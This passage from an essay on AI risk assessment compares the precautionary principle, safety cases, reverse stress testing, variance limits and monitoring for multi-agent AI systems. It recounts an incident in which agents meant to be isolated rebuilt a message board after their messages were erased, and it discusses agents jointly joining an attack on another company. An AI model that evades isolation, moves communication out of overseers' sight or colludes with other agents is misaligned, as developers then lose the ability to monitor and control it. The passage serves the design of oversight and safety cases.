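Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject this comparison where ruin is possible. They argue that nobody should take an action that might cause severe harm to the public worldwide unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They limit this rule to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They would therefore severely restrict genetically modified organisms, but they consider the possible harm from nuclear energy more limited and better understood.

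Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate until ruin is practically certain. This is correct if the yearly chance of ruin stays the same, but that chance may shrink as people learn. If it is 1 in 10,000 in the first year and halves every year, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000. Whether the chance shrinks for AI depends on whether safety improves faster than the systems' ability to cause harm.

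Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. This rule fails if delaying a technology also carries some chance of ruin, perhaps because the technology would have prevented a pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues avoid part of this problem by treating some natural risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived them for so long. Another rule would be to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and consider benefits only when those probabilities are equal. This would avoid the infinities, but it would require probabilities that are hard to estimate.

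Removing an AI system's ability to take certain actions is easier to defend than banning the system. An agent without access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever the agent's variance. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model, only prevention reduces the risk of an irreversible harm, but the model assumes that no reviewer can stop the harmful action in time. If a reviewer can, monitoring may be more useful than the model implies.

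Even a prohibition can fail. OpenAI intended to isolate its agents, but it did not make communication impossible. After a security investigation in early July, it switched to a fresh copy of the repository and erased the old messages. Within days, agents had set up a new message board in the new copy.

### Scenarios and safety cases

Another approach is to ask for an argument that others can examine rather than trust any single number. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a safety case as a structured argument, often based on evaluations, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Whoever presents a safety case has to state which failures they considered and why each is unlikely, information that a variance or an expected shortfall does not provide.

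Banks find scenarios through reverse stress testing, in which an analyst starts from the bank's failure and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee think this suits AI agents, because nobody can list all the dangerous situations in advance. For the July evaluation, an analyst might have started from an attack on another company and asked how agents could reach the internet, what they shared and why they might cooperate. The repository is a plausible answer to the first two questions, especially since agents had been exchanging messages through it in June.

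UBS ran stress tests but rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and a developer who wants to release an AI product has a similar incentive to reject them. A safety case can also fail because several of its arguments depend on the same assumption, such as that agents cannot communicate. If that assumption is false, those arguments are worth little, however many there are.

Quantitative estimates and tests are therefore still useful in a safety case. A forecast from near misses can be evidence against the claim that a certain response almost never occurs, and a test with many communicating agents can be evidence against the claim that their failures are independent. If an estimate looks reassuring, the developer should have to explain why the test would have revealed the danger if there were one.

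### What a limit on variance can still do

Most failures of AI systems are not catastrophes, and limiting variance can be useful for these. Developers of a customer-service agent, for instance, may want similar requests to get answers of similar quality. Such failures happen often enough to measure and are usually reversible. Variance worked reasonably well for Markowitz's diversified investors for the same reasons.

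Reliability can also help prevent larger failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can pass an error to another, which accepts it and passes it on. If each of 50 steps independently introduces an error 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 39 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the variance of each step falls from 0.0099 to about 0.001. But even here the developer has to require a good average as well as low variance, because an agent that fails 99 per cent of the time has the same variance as one that fails 1 per cent of the time.

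Steady behaviour makes unusual behaviour easier to spot. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an agent's return falls 6 below its average. If ordinary returns are normal with a standard deviation of 3, a false alarm will occur in about one run in 44. With a standard deviation of 1, the rate drops to about one in a billion, so people have more reason to take an alarm seriously. An alarm helps only if someone can still act after it sounds.

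The variance of a whole group of agents is also worth measuring. In the earlier example, the number of agents that join an attack has a variance of about 12 if they decide independently, but about 14,000 if a shared trigger makes all 1,200 join together. A developer can detect shared failures by comparing the measured variance with the variance expected from independent agents, but only if some of these failures have already occurred during testing.
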